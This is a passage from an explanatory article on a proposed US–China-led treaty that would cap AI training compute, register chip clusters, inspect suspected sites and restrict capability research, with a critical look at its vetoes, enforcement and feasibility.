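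Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10²². The ban would cover new models trained with as much compute as some already in use, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Each member would have 120 days to register the location, type and number of chips in its clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days. Members would also give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

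Under this arrangement, an international technical organisation would hold the registers, but the United States and China would pay its regular budget, appoint its head and each have a veto. It would have to give both countries everything it received, unfiltered, while other members might get summaries of test results. It would rely mainly on national intelligence agencies to find hidden sites. A member accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself, after which the United States and China would try to settle the matter.

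Those vetoes weaken the inspections. A suspected site would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after both leaders had approved the visit, so either leader could block an inspection on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for this clause, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to also check on each other with their own intelligence. Other members would have to trust the two powers' findings.

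The 500 MW site would break these rules, with about 22,000 times the computing power of the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored. It could exceed the limit on total computation for a training run in about two hours. If its host had not joined, members could impose sanctions, then use sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. MIRI expects most states to join, since members would get access to shared computing clusters and outsiders would lose their supply of advanced chips. But this site already has its chips, and MIRI relies on outsiders' chips wearing out and becoming obsolete, which would take years.

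If a catalogue were linked to the use of force, owners would have much more reason to hide their sites, and governments would dispute every entry. The draft calls for credible evidence, a public explanation and a review by the two leading powers, but images alone would not show a forbidden training run, and the review would come after the strike. Mistakes would also be more serious than in a service that only issues warnings.

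Another difficulty is that algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so after three years the 16-chip limit would have to drop to less than one chip to give the same protection. To avoid this, they would also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and monitoring where they work. They concede that a government could abuse such powers, but argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

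Some AI safety researchers who want to slow development prefer a controlled approach over a halt. They argue that safety research needs capable models, and that an agreement meant to last for decades may collapse before it achieves its purpose.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for their plan. They argue that the danger justifies the plan's burdens, noting that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. A government that thinks the risk is far smaller has little reason to accept the bans, the inspections or the loss of any lead it has in AI.

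It could still accept the early stages of the plan, which the proposal offers as one possible path. The United States and China would first exchange limited information and set up secure channels. They would then tell each other in confidence, once a year, the location and size of their data centres and what their most consequential AI systems could do. They would also announce large training runs in advance.

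The yearly exchange would work reasonably well for data centres but would be too slow for models, whose entries go out of date within months. Advance notice of training runs would be more useful, because it would arrive before the model existed.
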